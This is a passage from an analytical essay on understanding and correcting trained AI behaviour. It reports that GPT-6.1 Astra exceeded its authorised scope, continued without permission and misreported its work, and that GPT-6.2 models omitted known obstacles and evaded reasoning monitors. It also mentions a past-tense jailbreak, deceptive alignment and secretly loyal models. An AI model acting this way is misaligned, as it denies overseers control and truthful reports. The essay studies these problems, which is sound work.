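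In a June 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should explain how training produces a behaviour before trying to correct it. They criticise the habit of letting faults develop and patching them later. For example, when DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but not the model. Safety fine-tuning can also be fragile. According to work cited in the paper, further training on harmless data can weaken it, and asking a forbidden question in the past tense can bypass it.

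Biderman and colleagues accept the practical objection that companies are releasing models now and can't wait for a theory of training, and they present their programme as a supplement to immediate safeguards. They also argue that engineering isn't enough because, without a theory, success at one scale gives little guidance about the next. This argument is persuasive for frontier training, where each new model is by definition outside the range that developers have tested. But the programme needs many comparable runs, and the companies with the largest models have the least opportunity to make them.

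### Correcting behaviour in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 models showed progress and then a reversal within a few months. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October 2026, but OpenAI shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so because the model went beyond its authorised scope and in some tests misreported what it had done.

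According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the model had improved in that it was less likely to stop before completing a task. But it was also more likely to continue without permission or to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance scope against persistence. This looks like the side-effect problem in a frontier model, although the reports don't establish that the same change in training caused both results.

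At least two explanations fit. Rewards for finishing tasks may have taught the model to get around any obstacle, including a rule. Or the model may treat rules as it did before, but have more ways to break them because it is more capable. The first explanation suggests changing the rewards, while the second suggests that each gain in ability will need new training on limits. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it also planned to keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

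OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section on "blocker deception". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

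If OpenAI kept the same base model, the difference between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 suggests that post-training can shift these dispositions considerably, though much else may have changed between versions. The shelving shows that OpenAI could measure a failure well enough to stop a release, but not that it could have predicted the failure. We also can't tell from the later scores whether training removed the mechanism behind the failure or taught the model when to suppress the behavior.

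Automated research may make such corrections faster. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. This is evidence that AI systems can help correct known faults, but mitigating a fault doesn't require identifying its mechanism. Biderman and colleagues similarly warn that automated research in general can confuse optimisation with understanding. A search through enough training recipes might find one that works without helping developers predict when it will stop working. That may be good enough for a fault that tests can reliably detect, but not for deceptive alignment, because the search would also favour recipes that produce better-hidden deception.

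### Who gets to choose the disposition

Reliable control would also help people who want to give models harmful dispositions. In the pirate example, the same calculation lets a developer strengthen a habit or remove it. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A company or government could use such methods to make a model secretly loyal to them.

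One reply is that better control should help careful developers more than people who want to do damage. Harmful training is already easy, as emergent misalignment shows, whereas a safe model has to behave well in every situation that matters. This argument is convincing for crude misuse but not for a hidden loyalty, which would have to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged and survive later training. Anyone installing one would have to pass much the same five tests as a developer who wanted honesty, so better control would help them too.

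Another reply is that methods for measuring a disposition also help outsiders detect it, but only if those outsiders can examine the model and perhaps its training history. Reading the training data may not be enough, since a model can pick up another model's preference by training on lists of numbers the other model generated. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data can also limit the damage done by someone who steals or modifies the model, but it doesn't protect against the developer, who decides what to filter.
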